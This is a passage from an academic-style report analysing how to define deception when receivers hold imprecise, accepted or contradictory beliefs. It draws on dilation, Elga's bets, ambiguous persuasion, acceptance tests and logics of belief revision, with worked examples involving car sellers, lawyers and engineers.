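| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The buyer's set of probabilities now runs from 0.39 to 0.78 or from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the message. Each message moves every probability in the same direction because they all rest on the same assumptions about how often sellers of sound cars and sellers of faulty cars send it. When the assumptions differ on whether a message is evidence for a sound car or a faulty one, the message can raise some probabilities and lower others.

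### White's coin

Someone tosses a fair coin, and the receiver knows nothing about an unrelated claim, X. The sender knows how the coin landed and whether X is true. It truthfully says "agree" if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if the coin landed tails and X is false. Otherwise it says "disagree".

Each member of the receiver's set gives X some probability q. Before the message, they all give heads a probability of 0.5. After "agree", a member's credence in heads becomes

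0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1−q)) = q,

and after "disagree" it becomes 1−q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the receiver goes from a credence of exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever message it gets. This is dilation, the widening of a set of probabilities by new information, whatever that information turns out to be.

The philosopher Roger White thinks this shows a problem with imprecise credences, because someone who knows nothing about X seems to learn nothing about the coin from hearing that the two agree. White also appeals to the reflection principle, which says roughly that people's credences should match the credences they expect to have later. The receiver knows that its credence in heads will soon be the whole interval, so by this principle its credence should already be the whole interval, even though the coin is fair.

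The usual reply to the first point is that the message is irrelevant only if q is exactly 0.5. Otherwise, "agree" is evidence for heads if X is probably true and for tails if X is probably false. The encyclopedia notes that people with different precise opinions about X would come to disagree about the coin without any of them reasoning badly.

Each member also satisfies the reflection principle. It assigns the two messages equal probability, so its expected later credence in heads is 0.5q + 0.5(1−q), which is 0.5. The receiver's belief state after "agree" differs from its state after "disagree", although the interval for heads is the same. For example, the member that gives heads 0.8 after "agree" gives it 0.2 after "disagree". Joyce and others conclude that the belief state is the set itself, and that the interval leaves out part of it.

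This reply seems right, but it is odd that new information, which usually helps people make decisions, can get in the way here. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider whether changing the updating rule or excluding some sets of probabilities would help. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to lose opinions as they gain evidence. If so, giving up imprecise credences would not remove the problem.

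### Elga's bets

Elga's objection concerns decisions. He considers two bets on a claim H, offered one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

Suppose this person's credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from $12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If each bet is optional, as seems natural, the person may refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

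One could require the person to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. Elga replies that if the evidence does not justify an exact credence, it can hardly justify an exact price for a ticket. He later acknowledged the philosopher Sarah Moss's finding that people who follow this rule may also bet in ways that no rational person with precise credences would. The rule would also be useless for White's coin, since the midpoint is 0.5 before and after either message.

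Others have defended imprecise credences against Elga's argument. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga did not exclude every decision rule for sets of probabilities, and at least one kind forbids refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make a sequence of choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness avoids the problem.

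Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent has precise credences. This matters less for judging deception than for the theory of rationality, because the receivers discussed here are not perfectly rational. A buyer who foolishly refuses both of Elga's bets can still have been deceived about a car. White's objection is a bigger threat, because whether we judge the receiver deceived depends on how the set of probabilities changes in response to a message.

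### Rules for a set

With two states, Sobel's definition counts a message as deceptive if another message would have left the receiver with a higher credence in the truth. There are at least three ways to extend this idea, or the simpler idea of a false belief, to a set:

1. **Every member.** A message is deceptive if there is another message after which every member would have given the truth a higher probability.
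2. **Some member.** A message is deceptive if there is another message after which at least one member would have given the truth a higher probability.
3. **Threshold.** The receiver has a false belief if every member gives a false claim at least some fixed probability, such as 0.7.

For the buyer whose credences in "sound" started between 0.3 and 0.7, "It has never given any trouble" is deceptive under the first two rules, because every member of the set would have been closer to the truth if the seller had said "The gearbox slips". Under the third rule, with a threshold of 0.7, the seller has made the buyer's credences less accurate but has not produced a false belief, since some members give "sound" only 0.39.

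The every-member rule is appealing because it relies only on what holds for every member of the set. If the receiver's evidence leaves open which member is right, an accusation of deception should not depend on picking one. The rule also guarantees that a sender with finitely many messages can avoid deceiving. The sender can choose any member and send the message that most raises that member's probability for the truth. No other message would then have been better for every member.

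The rule must compare the message with the same alternative for every member of the set. Suppose the set for White's coin contains only two members, with q at 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin lands heads. If the sender says nothing, both members stay at 0.5. The first would have given heads 0.8 after "disagree", and the second would have given it 0.8 after "agree". Each member would have moved closer to the truth after one of the two available messages, but that same message would have moved the other member further away, so it would be strange to accuse the sender of deceiving by silence.

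The rule is too lenient if the set includes extreme members. A member that gives "sound" a probability of exactly 0 or 1 will keep it there after any evidence that does not rule the claim out, so a buyer whose set runs from 0 to 1 never meets the condition. The encyclopedia discusses this as belief inertia. Walley accepts it as a consequence of modelling complete ignorance, while the philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that such a set is never a legitimate belief state. One can amend the rule to require that no member be closer to the truth than it would have been after the alternative, and that at least one be further away. A sender can still always avoid deceiving, because any finite list of messages includes at least one that no other message beats in this way.

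The strongest argument for the some-member rule involves receivers who judge each option by its worst expected result across the set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. A single member can determine what such a receiver does, so a sender who changes only that member may do as much harm as one who changes them all. The rule might also suit a regulator who wants to protect people from statements with several reasonable interpretations. But the rule makes deception very hard to avoid, as White's coin shows.

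The threshold rule fits definitions that require a false belief, such as Carson's. Members of the set can disagree as long as all of them are confident enough, and the rule does not require tracking each member from one message to the next. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule does not count damage to the receiver's beliefs that falls short of conviction. It also does not identify who caused the belief, so it cannot establish deception by itself.

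In practice, one often knows only the interval of credences after each message, which may be enough for the first two rules. If the highest credence in the truth after the sender's message is below the lowest after the alternative, every member did worse. If either end of the interval is lower after the sender's message than after the alternative, at least one member did worse. Otherwise the intervals are not enough to tell. With White's coin, the interval is the same after both messages, even though every member except the one with q at 0.5 has a different credence after each.

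### A truthful message about a coin

Suppose the coin lands heads, the sender can say only "agree" or "disagree", and we want to know whether it deceived the receiver about the coin. The probability of heads would have been higher after "disagree" for members with q below 0.5, and higher after "agree" for members with q above 0.5.

Both messages are therefore deceptive under the some-member rule, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The sender cannot avoid deceiving, so Sobel's result that a non-deceptive strategy always exists fails under this rule. Neither message is deceptive under the every-member rule, because neither is better for every member of the set. Under the threshold rule, the receiver has no false belief after either message, since some members assign tails zero probability.

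The verdict would change if the sender could also say "heads". Hearing "heads" would have brought every member except the one with q equal to 1 closer to the truth than "agree" did. Under the amended every-member rule, "agree" would be deceptive, because the sender withheld something that would have helped. This seems reasonable if the sender was free to reveal how the coin landed.

These verdicts concern only the coin. In Sobel's model, the state is what the sender observes, which here includes whether X is true. Suppose the coin landed heads and X is true. A receiver that trusts the sender gives this combination a probability of q after "agree" and 0 after "disagree". The truthful message is then deceptive for no member, while the false one is deceptive for every member with q above 0. Under the some-member rule, the sender can therefore avoid deceiving the receiver about the whole state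 by telling the truth, but it cannot avoid deceiving the receiver about the coin.

Some of the trouble comes from judging the coin separately and would arise even with a single credence. If q is exactly 0.8, the coin has landed heads and X is false, an honest sender says "disagree", which lowers the receiver's credence in heads to 0.2. The lie "agree" would have raised it to 0.8. Judged by the coin alone, the honest message is deceptive and the lie is not. When the receiver has a set of probabilities instead, the sender can't avoid being judged deceptive even by lying.

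### Losing a definite credence

Dilation leaves the receiver without the definite credence it had before. Whether that could amount to deception depends partly on whether deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one person can deceive another either by causing them to acquire a false belief or by causing them to lose a true one. Others count only the first as deception, because a person who has merely stopped believing something is not mistaken about it.

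In White's case, the receiver had no true belief about how the coin landed, only a credence of 0.5, and it still believes the coin was fair. So on either side's view, the sender has not deceived it about the coin. The receiver has lost a useful basis for betting, but that is a separate objection to what the sender did.

With a biased coin, dilation can destroy a true belief. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, it has landed heads, and the receiver counts as believing a claim if every member gives it at least 0.8. At first, the receiver believes that the coin landed heads. The receiver's probabilities for X run from 0.1 to 0.9. After "agree", a member's credence in heads is

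0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1−q)),

which is 0.5 when q is 0.1 and about 0.99 when q is 0.9. After "disagree", the two figures change places. The receiver therefore loses its true belief whichever message it hears. If the sender spoke in order to bring this about, Chisholm and Feehan's broader notion seems to apply, even though the sender told the truth.

This result is hard to accept without qualification, because true statements often give people good reason to doubt what they believe. A lawyer who reveals that a witness has poor eyesight may cause the jury to lose a true belief, but few people would call that deception. A company that exaggerates the disagreement among scientists takes away a true belief about the science, but it also gives people a false belief about the state of the evidence. When a sender has made a receiver less certain, it is therefore worth checking whether the receiver now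 has a false belief about the evidence. Giving the receiver such a belief would count as deception on the narrower view too.

### Senders who profit from ambiguity

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) studies how a sender could exploit dilation. It extends a model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which the sender commits in advance to a test that determines how its messages depend on the truth. In the extended model, the sender commits to a set of possible tests instead of one. A third party draws a ball from an urn to decide which test to use, and neither the sender nor the receiver knows the result of the draw or the mix of balls in the urn. The receiver updates on each possible test separately and judges each option by its worst expected result.

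In their main example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic that may not work as well. Suppose an effective drug is worth 10 to the physician and an ineffective one is worth 0. The brand-name drug works but costs 4, and the physician assigns a probability of 0.8 to the generic being effective. Without further information, the physician prescribes the generic, because it is worth 8 on average and the brand-name drug is worth 6.

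If the company has to use a single test with known properties, its best option is one that always returns "ineffective" when the generic is ineffective and sometimes does so when it is effective. The physician switches once the probability that the generic is ineffective reaches 0.4. That probability starts at 0.2 and must still average 0.2 after the test, so the company can get the physician to switch at most half the time.

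With an ambiguous test, it can succeed every time. One possible test always reports the truth, and the other always reports the opposite. After either report, the physician's set contains a probability of 0 and a probability of 1 that the generic is effective. The worst expected result from the generic is therefore 0, compared with 6 from the brand-name drug. This has the same structure as White's coin, with the test's reliability as the unknown claim.

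The company has not deceived the physician under the every-member rule or the threshold rule, because the two members move in opposite directions and the physician ends up convinced of nothing. Under the some-member rule, both reports are deceptive. Sobel's notion of damage doesn't help here, since the physician prescribes the same drug after either report. But if the generic is effective and a credence of 0.8 is enough for belief, the company has caused the physician to lose a true belief. Because it did so on purpose and for profit, this is a better example of Chisholm and Feehan's second kind of deception than the coin example is. Anyone who thinks it is not deception can say that the company manipulated the physician.

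Beauchêne and colleagues show that a sender can protect itself from the uncertainty of a test chosen from an unknown urn, which it would normally dislike if it also fears the worst case. It does this with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors. By spreading the possible tests across these messages, the sender can get close to the payoff from its best test whichever ball the third party draws. In an example with three drugs to choose from, this raises the value of persuasion to the company from 1/2 to 2/3. They also find a case in which a sender that would reveal everything to an ordinary receiver does better by being ambiguous when the receiver fears the worst.

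The exploitation depends on when the receiver decides. Suppose the physician chooses a plan before seeing the report. Whichever test is in use, always prescribing the generic is worth 8 on average, and always prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 6. Following the report is worth 9.2 if the test is truthful but only 4.8 if it reports the opposite. Doing the reverse of what the report suggests also has a worst case of 4.8. So the best plan is to ignore the report and prescribe the generic. The physician abandons this plan only because the report, once it arrives, makes the generic look risky.

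*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) points out that the receiver's strategy in this model is usually not the one it would have chosen in advance. The note describes a restriction on the receiver's beliefs, called rectangularity, that removes the conflict. *Ambiguous persuasion* (Cheng, 2025) analyses a version of the game in which the receiver commits to a plan for every message. So whether an ambiguous sender can exploit a receiver depends partly on how the receiver makes decisions, which a set of probabilities does not specify.

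### No ordinary score for sets

We can't settle these cases by measuring how accurate the receiver's beliefs are before and after a message. Proper scoring rules can do this for single credences, but they have no satisfactory equivalent for sets of probabilities.

White's coin shows why. A credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the coin landed heads or tails. The interval from 0 to 1 treats heads and tails alike, so its penalty should also be the same either way. If that penalty is above 0.25, the credence of 0.5 is always more accurate, and nobody who cares about accuracy should have the interval. If it is below 0.25, the interval is always more accurate, even for a coin known to be fair. If it is exactly 0.25, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. None of these results fits the idea that a fair coin calls for 0.5 and an unknown one for the interval.

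Miriam Schoenfield uses considerations of this kind to argue that people who care only about accuracy must reject the view that evidence can require imprecise credences. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a related result about forecasting. A strictly proper scoring rule makes reporting one's real opinion the uniquely best policy when forecasts are precise, but no score that consists of a single real number can do this for imprecise forecasts.

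Given these results, one cannot choose between the every-member and some-member rules by asking which messages lower the accuracy of the whole set. Receivers may still have imprecise credences, and one can still score each member of the set separately. But the members may then disagree, which was the original problem.

### Answers that change with the wording

Suppose a language model gives "the car is sound" probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 on three wordings of the same question. The spread has several possible explanations, and only one of them is an imprecise belief. So the spread alone doesn't justify treating the model's credence as a set of probabilities from 0.55 to 0.85 and applying the rules above.

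The model may have a single credence that the questions measure badly. Levi distinguished a definite belief that is hard to elicit or introspect from a belief that is itself indefinite, and only an indefinite belief needs a set of distributions to represent it. For the more capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one hidden number predicted answers to many differently worded questions quite well, which favours the single-credence explanation. Or the model may form a new, definite opinion in response to each wording. The sender then affects the opinion formed in the conversation where the message arrives, and the other two answers may be irrelevant.

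A receiver's choices can provide some evidence of whether it has the whole range or a single credence. A receiver that has the whole range, and bets only when every member favours the bet, would refuse either to buy or to sell a $1 ticket on "sound" at 70 cents. It would still refuse to buy at 69 cents. A receiver with a single credence that cares only about average winnings would accept at least one of the two trades at any price. However, a receiver that simply dislikes risk might also refuse both.

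A test devised by Daniel Ellsberg avoids this confusion. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they held a single probability distribution, the first preference would imply that they think red is more probable than blue, and the second would imply the opposite. Dislike of risk cannot explain this, because all the bets have the same prize. Another possible explanation, which the encyclopedia attributes to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. A receiver worried about deception has good reason to suspect this.

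One can also check whether the answers update as members of a set of probabilities should. Suppose a model gives "sound" 0.50 on one wording and 0.70 on another before the seller speaks. If it accepts that the seller would say "It has never given any trouble" with probability nine in ten if "sound" is true and six in ten if it is false, the answers should rise to 0.60 and 0.78 after the remark. If they become 0.75 and 0.65, and repeated trials give the same result, the answers to the two wordings do not behave as two members of one set. Treating them as members would produce a verdict about a belief state the model does not have.

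## Reading belief as accepting a premise

The purchasing office has no opinion about whether a certificate is genuine. But once a clerk has filed it as valid, the office approves the supplier, pays it in advance and skips the inspection of the first delivery. It relies on the claim that the certificate is genuine in one decision after another. On the acceptance reading, this is enough to say that the office believes the claim for the purpose of judging deception, whether or not anyone there has a credence in it. (The examples in this section are illustrations unless they carry a source.)

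### What accepting a claim involves

Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the classic description of accepting a claim as taking it as a premise when deciding what to do. L. Jonathan Cohen worked out the contrast with belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. He describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which comes in degrees and which people cannot choose, and acceptance as voluntary and all-or-nothing. The standard example is a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but accepts in court that he is not.

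Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, emphasises that acceptance depends on context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition or pretence. The lawyer, for instance, really does plan her case around her client's innocence.

Robert Stalnaker uses "accept" more broadly, to mean treating a claim as true and ignoring, for the moment, the possibility that it is false. Believing a claim is one way to accept it, and assuming it to keep a conversation going is another. For example, an unmarried host may let a guest talk about "your husband" all evening and answer as if the husband existed.

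On all three accounts, someone can accept a claim while having a low credence in it. Ward and colleagues' test examines only one decision, so it cannot distinguish accepting a premise from taking a precaution. The homeowner who bought flood insurance acted as she would have if she had known her house would flood. But she also kept her piano on the ground floor and laid new carpets, which someone who used "my house will flood" as a premise would not have done.

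### Looking for the premise in several decisions

The fuller notion of acceptance needs a test that covers the range of decisions to which the claim is relevant.

1. List those decisions before looking at any results. Include some that the sender did not have in mind.
2. Carry out the three-step behavioural procedure for each one.
3. Set aside any decision in which the receiver chooses the same thing with proof that the claim is true as with proof that it is false.
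4. Count how many of the remaining choices match the one the receiver makes with proof that the claim is true.

If all or nearly all of the decisions match, the receiver accepts the claim generally. If the matches are all in one kind of decision, such as those about insurance, the receiver accepts the claim for that purpose, and the verdict should name the purpose. If the matches follow no pattern, the receiver does not accept the claim. When a receiver's choices vary from one trial to the next, one can calculate the behavioural score separately for each decision and look at the lowest.

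The list should leave out extreme stakes, or nobody would accept anything. A buyer who is convinced that a car is sound would still refuse to bet her house against a dollar on it. Suppose that wrongly acting on the claim costs the receiver *a*, and wrongly ignoring it costs *b*. A receiver with a coherent credence *c* that wants to keep its average cost low will act on the claim when

c > a / (a + b).

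If *a* ranges from a third of *b* to three times *b*, the thresholds range from 0.25 to 0.75, so relying on the claim in every decision requires a credence above 0.75. If *a* can be as much as nine times *b*, it requires a credence above 0.9. The choice of range therefore determines how firm a belief has to be. One can select decisions for an incoherent receiver in the same way.

### The lawyer and the engineer

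A man accused of theft falsely tells his lawyer that he is innocent. She privately thinks he did it, but in court she accepts as a premise that he is innocent and asks the jury to acquit him. She would make the same speech even if someone proved to her that he was guilty. She therefore does not satisfy the clause "would have acted differently", so on the causal definition she does not believe that he is innocent.

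The clause gives the right result for the wrong reason. It would also exclude a trusting colleague who believed the client's whole story, because the colleague too would make the same speech either way. The client would have fooled the colleague but not the lawyer, and their speeches in court would not reveal which of them was fooled.

The engineer raises the opposite problem. He has to decide how much weight to hang from a steel cable. One in ten cables of this type is weak, but this one is strong. To be safe, he assumes it is weak and limits the load to 3 tonnes. He would also choose 3 tonnes if he knew the cable was weak, but 5 tonnes if he knew it was strong. He therefore satisfies both halves of the causal belief clause and counts as believing that the cable is weak, even though he would say, if asked, that it is probably strong.

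The table applies the longer test to all three people. For the engineer, one of the added decisions is whether to use the cable as a crane's safety link, which has to snap before an overload tips the crane over.

| Receiver and claim | Decision | Choice now | With proof that the claim is true | With proof that it is false | Relies on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting lawyer, "he is innocent" | Ask for an acquittal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No result |
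| Doubting lawyer | Search for the real thief | No | Yes | No | No |
| Doubting lawyer | Leave her bag with the client | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trusting lawyer, "he is innocent" | Ask for an acquittal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No result |
| Trusting lawyer | Search for the real thief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusting lawyer | Leave her bag with the client | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineer, "the cable is weak" | Maximum load | 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 5 tonnes | Yes |
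| Engineer | Send the cable back | No | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Use it as the crane's safety link | No | Yes | No | No |

The trusting lawyer relies on the client's innocence in both decisions that depend on it, and the doubting lawyer relies on it in neither. The engineer relies on the cable's weakness in only one decision out of three. In the safety link decision, he assumes that the cable is strong because a strong cable is the dangerous one there, even though his evidence about the cable has not changed.

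The doubting lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court, in Cohen's sense, but the table does not show this. Detecting it requires changing the premise without changing her opinion. If the client changed his plea to guilty, she would ask for a light sentence instead of an acquittal, though her opinion of what he did would not change. This check is also useful for an office that follows a rulebook, because one can change a rule and see which decisions change. The check shows that the receiver is using a premise, but not that the receiver takes the premise to be true.

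### Whether supplying a premise is deception

Getting someone to accept a premise for a single purpose isn't enough to deceive them. The lawyer uses the false premise her client wanted her to use, but he hasn't fooled her. Soter discusses people who seem to have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence, and suggests that these are really reasons to accept it. For example, a woman might accept that an old friend is innocent because he is her friend. If she would have done so whatever he said, his lie did not deceive her.

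Cases where a lie leads someone to rely on a claim that they doubt are harder to judge. In *Hayward v Zurich Insurance* (2016), an insurer suspected that a man was exaggerating a back injury but settled his claim anyway, partly because a court might have believed him. The insurer later found better evidence, and the UK Supreme Court let it undo the settlement. The insurer did not have to prove that it had believed him, because his false statements had influenced its decision to settle. This seems a fair rule for deciding who should bear the loss, but it is more natural to say that he tried and failed to deceive the insurer, even though he got the money.

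One way to repair the causal definition is to replace its single decision with the longer test. The trusting lawyer then has a false belief, while the doubting lawyer and the engineer do not. The longer test requires much more information about the receiver. If there is time to check only one more decision, the best choice is one like the crane's safety link, where the opposite mistake is the dangerous one, because a receiver that is only being cautious will change its assumption there and a convinced one will not.

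Another repair is to look for a different false claim. Suppose the true rate of weak cables is one in ten thousand, and the supplier says one in ten so that the engineer will buy a spare. The engineer still doesn't believe his own cable is weak, but he relies on the figure of one in ten when he sets loads, orders spares and writes the safety manual, and he would do all of these differently if he knew the true rate. The supplier has therefore deceived him about that rate. The insurance seller, by contrast, gave the homeowner a true figure for the risk of flooding, so she has no false claim of this kind to rely on.

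### Receivers with all-or-nothing beliefs

To reason about artificial agents, computer scientists often use logics in which an agent either believes a claim or doesn't. In these logics, the receiver has a set of states it considers possible, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. When it believes a message, it removes the states in which the message is false.

Suppose a car buyer begins with two possible states, "sound" and "faulty". A mechanic says that the car is faulty, and the buyer believes him, so she removes "sound". Then the seller says that the car is sound. If the buyer believes this too, she has to remove "faulty", which leaves an empty set. Every claim is true in all the states of an empty set, because the set contains no state in which the claim is false. So the buyer now believes every claim, including both that the car is sound and that it is faulty.

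This makes a definition based on whether the receiver has a false belief useless, because the buyer has every false belief. Only the conditions on the sender prevent us from concluding that the seller deceived her about Napoleon. An honest message can also lead a receiver to believe everything. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011), this happens to someone with a mistaken belief who hears the truth and accepts it.

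Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three kinds of addressee. A credulous addressee believes whatever it hears, even if its beliefs become inconsistent, as the car buyer's did. A sceptical addressee rejects any message that contradicts what it already believes. A belief-revising addressee accepts the message and gives up whatever conflicts with it. It ranks the possible states by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones, so a surprising message changes the ranking without ruling out every state.

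A sceptical buyer who correctly believes that the car is faulty keeps that belief when the seller says it is sound. But she may acquire a false belief about the seller. In one of van Ditmarsch's models, a sceptical addressee who hears an unbelievable lie concludes that the speaker is honestly mistaken. If the buyer reasons this way, the seller has failed to deceive her about the car, but she wrongly thinks that he believes what he said. If he also intended her to think that, he has deceived her about himself.

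An unsuccessful lie can also reveal the truth. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each have a whole number, zero or higher. Each sees only their own number, but both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2, Bill has 3, and Anne falsely claims to know Bill's number. Bill doesn't believe her, because she could know it only if she had 0, and he knows that she has 2 or 4. But the lie gives him a reason to think that she has 2. If she had 4, she would know that he had 3 or 5 and that the lie would fail. If she had 2, she would think that he might have 1, in which case he would believe her.

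One can also keep the credulous addressee and change the logic. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a claim can be true, false, or both, and a contradiction does not imply everything. The card game Coup, in which players lie about their cards, inspired the work. Suppose Cath says that she holds a club and then says that she doesn't, and Anne believes both statements. In the usual logic, Anne now believes everything. The paraconsistent logic adds a third state, in which "Cath holds a club" is both true and false. Neither announcement rules out this state, so Anne can believe the claim and its denial without believing everything.

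Anne may later recover from the contradiction, for example when Cath shows her card. But in the version of the model that allows for lies the listener believes, treating the new evidence as certain would empty Anne's set of states again, so Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch suggest ranking the states by plausibility here too. Another version can't distinguish a lie from a mistake or a random malfunction. It can describe the receiver's confusion, but someone judging deception would need separate evidence about the sender.

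The table shows what each kind of buyer believes after the mechanic truthfully says the car is faulty and the seller says it is sound.

| Buyer | Believes "sound" (false) | Believes "faulty" (true) | Believes every other falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, usual logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credulous, paraconsistent logic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | No |
| Belief-revising | Yes | No | No |

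### Logical definitions of deception

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews several definitions of deception written in logics of this kind and compares them with the conditions most philosophers require. The sender must believe the claim is false, or at least not believe it is true. The deception must have an addressee, and the sender must intend it, provide evidence for the false claim, and succeed. None of the reviewed definitions satisfies all these conditions.

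Barry O'Neill's definition is the simplest. If B stands for "believes", I for "intends", *s* for the sender and *r* for the receiver, the sender deceives the receiver about *p* when

I<sub>s</sub>B<sub>r</sub>p ∧ B<sub>s</sub>¬p ∧ B<sub>r</sub>p.

By this definition, a sender deceives a receiver when the sender intends the receiver to believe *p*, the sender believes that *p* is false, and the receiver believes *p*. Heidenreich points out that the sender need not provide any evidence, which matters a great deal when the receiver believes everything. Suppose two honest witnesses contradict each other, and a credulous receiver ends up believing everything as a result. Then even someone who has said nothing has deceived the receiver if they intend it to believe something they believe is false.

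Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada define eight forms of deception, based on Chisholm and Feehan's distinctions. The sender either says something it believes to be false or fails to say what it believes to be true. Either act can have any of four results: the receiver starts to believe a falsehood, continues to believe one, loses a true belief, or continues to lack one. A receiver that believes everything has every false belief and lacks no true one. It therefore meets the receiver's side of the definition for every falsehood in the four forms that involve having a false belief, and the other four forms are impossible. These definitions fit a buyer who revises her beliefs much better, since the seller's lie both gives her a false belief and takes away a true one.

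Sakama and colleagues also define a kind of deception that Sakama later called a half-truth. The sender says something true and expects the receiver to draw a false conclusion from it, unless the receiver already believes otherwise. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent truthfully says that a parquet floor shines brightly, intending the customer to infer that it is of high quality. A customer with contradictory beliefs about the floor might draw this conclusion while discussing the price and reject it while discussing repairs. To describe that customer, we need to know which beliefs the customer relies on in which situations.

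### Contradictory believers as divided believers

The philosopher David Lewis described his own contradictory beliefs about Princeton in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Yet he did not believe everything, or even all three claims together. His beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

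Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea by asking what information a person can use for different purposes. Someone may recognise at once that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", yet be unable to think of an example when asked for one. It would be misleading to say simply that this person has the information or lacks it, because they have it for the purpose of confirming that "dreamt" is an example but not for the purpose of coming up with one.

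Suppose a house has a leaking roof. The buyer has a surveyor's report that says so and a letter from the seller that says the roof is sound. She usually relies on the report for insurance, where she acts as though the roof is sound in one decision out of ten, and on the letter for building work, where she does so in nine out of ten. This pattern shows that she accepts the seller's claim for planning building work but not for buying insurance. Counting all the decisions together would hide the difference, because she relies on the claim in 10 out of 20. If the letter caused her to accept the claim for planning building work, and the seller intended this, the seller deceived her for that purpose.

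This approach can also make Sobel's definition usable again. Suppose that for insurance purposes the buyer's credence that the roof leaks is 0.95, and would have been the same whatever the seller wrote. For building purposes it is 0.2, but would have been 0.9 if the seller had admitted the leak. If each pair of credences in "leaks" and "sound" adds up to 1, the definition applies to each pair without any repair. The letter is deceptive for building purposes and makes no difference for insurance. Each pair guides its own decisions, so one doesn't need a rule for combining them, as one would with a set of probabilities.

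Dividing the buyer's beliefs into fragments also explains why she doesn't believe everything. No fragment contains both the letter's claim and the report's, so she never reasons from the contradiction. Cohen's account of acceptance needs some similar separation. He holds that people accept whatever they can see follows from the premises they accept, so someone who accepted both claims in one context could be committed to any conclusion.

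### The cost of a verdict for particular purposes

A drawback of this answer is that there may be no overall verdict on whether the seller deceived the buyer, only verdicts relative to particular purposes. A court can often manage without an overall verdict. If the buyer claims the extra cost of the building work, the court can ask whether she was deceived when she planned that work. But someone who has to label the seller deceptive or honest must decide how many purposes, or which ones, are enough.

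The answer also depends on how one groups decisions by purpose. If the purposes are narrow enough, almost any receiver who behaves inconsistently will be deceived for some purposes and not for others. If every decision has its own purpose, the test is the same as the single-decision test. To avoid this, one can form the groups from some of the decisions and check whether they predict the rest. The house buyer passes this check if her next insurance decision follows the surveyor's report. Cleo, whose measures of confidence ranked the same cars in different orders, has two or more fragments only if new questions of each type produce the same rankings again, because otherwise dividing her beliefs would not explain her answers.

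Senders may also use the division as an excuse. A seller could disclose the leak in an annex that the buyer will show only to her insurer, and later say that she knew about it all along. She did know for insurance purposes. But if the seller put the truth there because the buyer would not use it when planning the building work, the disclosure was part of the deception. She could have compared the annex with the letter, just as Lewis could have compared his beliefs about the street and the railway. Not doing so may have been careless, but that doesn't rule out her having been deceived.

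## Deciding whether the sender caused the false belief

A buyer who wrongly believes that a roof is sound may have believed it before the seller said a word. The three readings of belief only establish what the receiver believes after the message. To hold the seller responsible, we have to compare that belief with a baseline, the state the buyer would have been in had the seller acted otherwise. "Otherwise" can mean several things, and the verdict may depend on which we choose. (Numerical examples without a source are again illustrations.)

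### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the receiver's state just before the message. If the roof leaks and the seller's remarks raise the buyer's credence that it is sound from 0.6 to 0.8, the seller has moved that credence further from the truth.

Sobel instead compares the message with others the sender could have sent. His definition gives no special place to the receiver's earlier beliefs or to silence. If the receiver learns nothing from silence, comparing a message with silence is the same as comparing it with the receiver's earlier state. But silence is often informative. For example, a buyer who asks about the roof and gets no answer will probably suspect a leak.

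The causal definition concerns the sender's reason for acting. Ward and colleagues require that the sender would have decided differently if the effect on the receiver had already been in place. They say their condition on the receiver means that it is in fact caused to have a false belief, but the condition only requires that the receiver has a false belief. It doesn't compare that belief with what the receiver would have believed if the sender had acted differently.

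These baselines give different results for the war game. A weak signaller that defends has deceived nobody if the baseline is the earlier state, because the defence leaves the target's credence unchanged and the target would have believed "strong" anyway. The defence is still deceptive under both Sobel's definition and the causal one.

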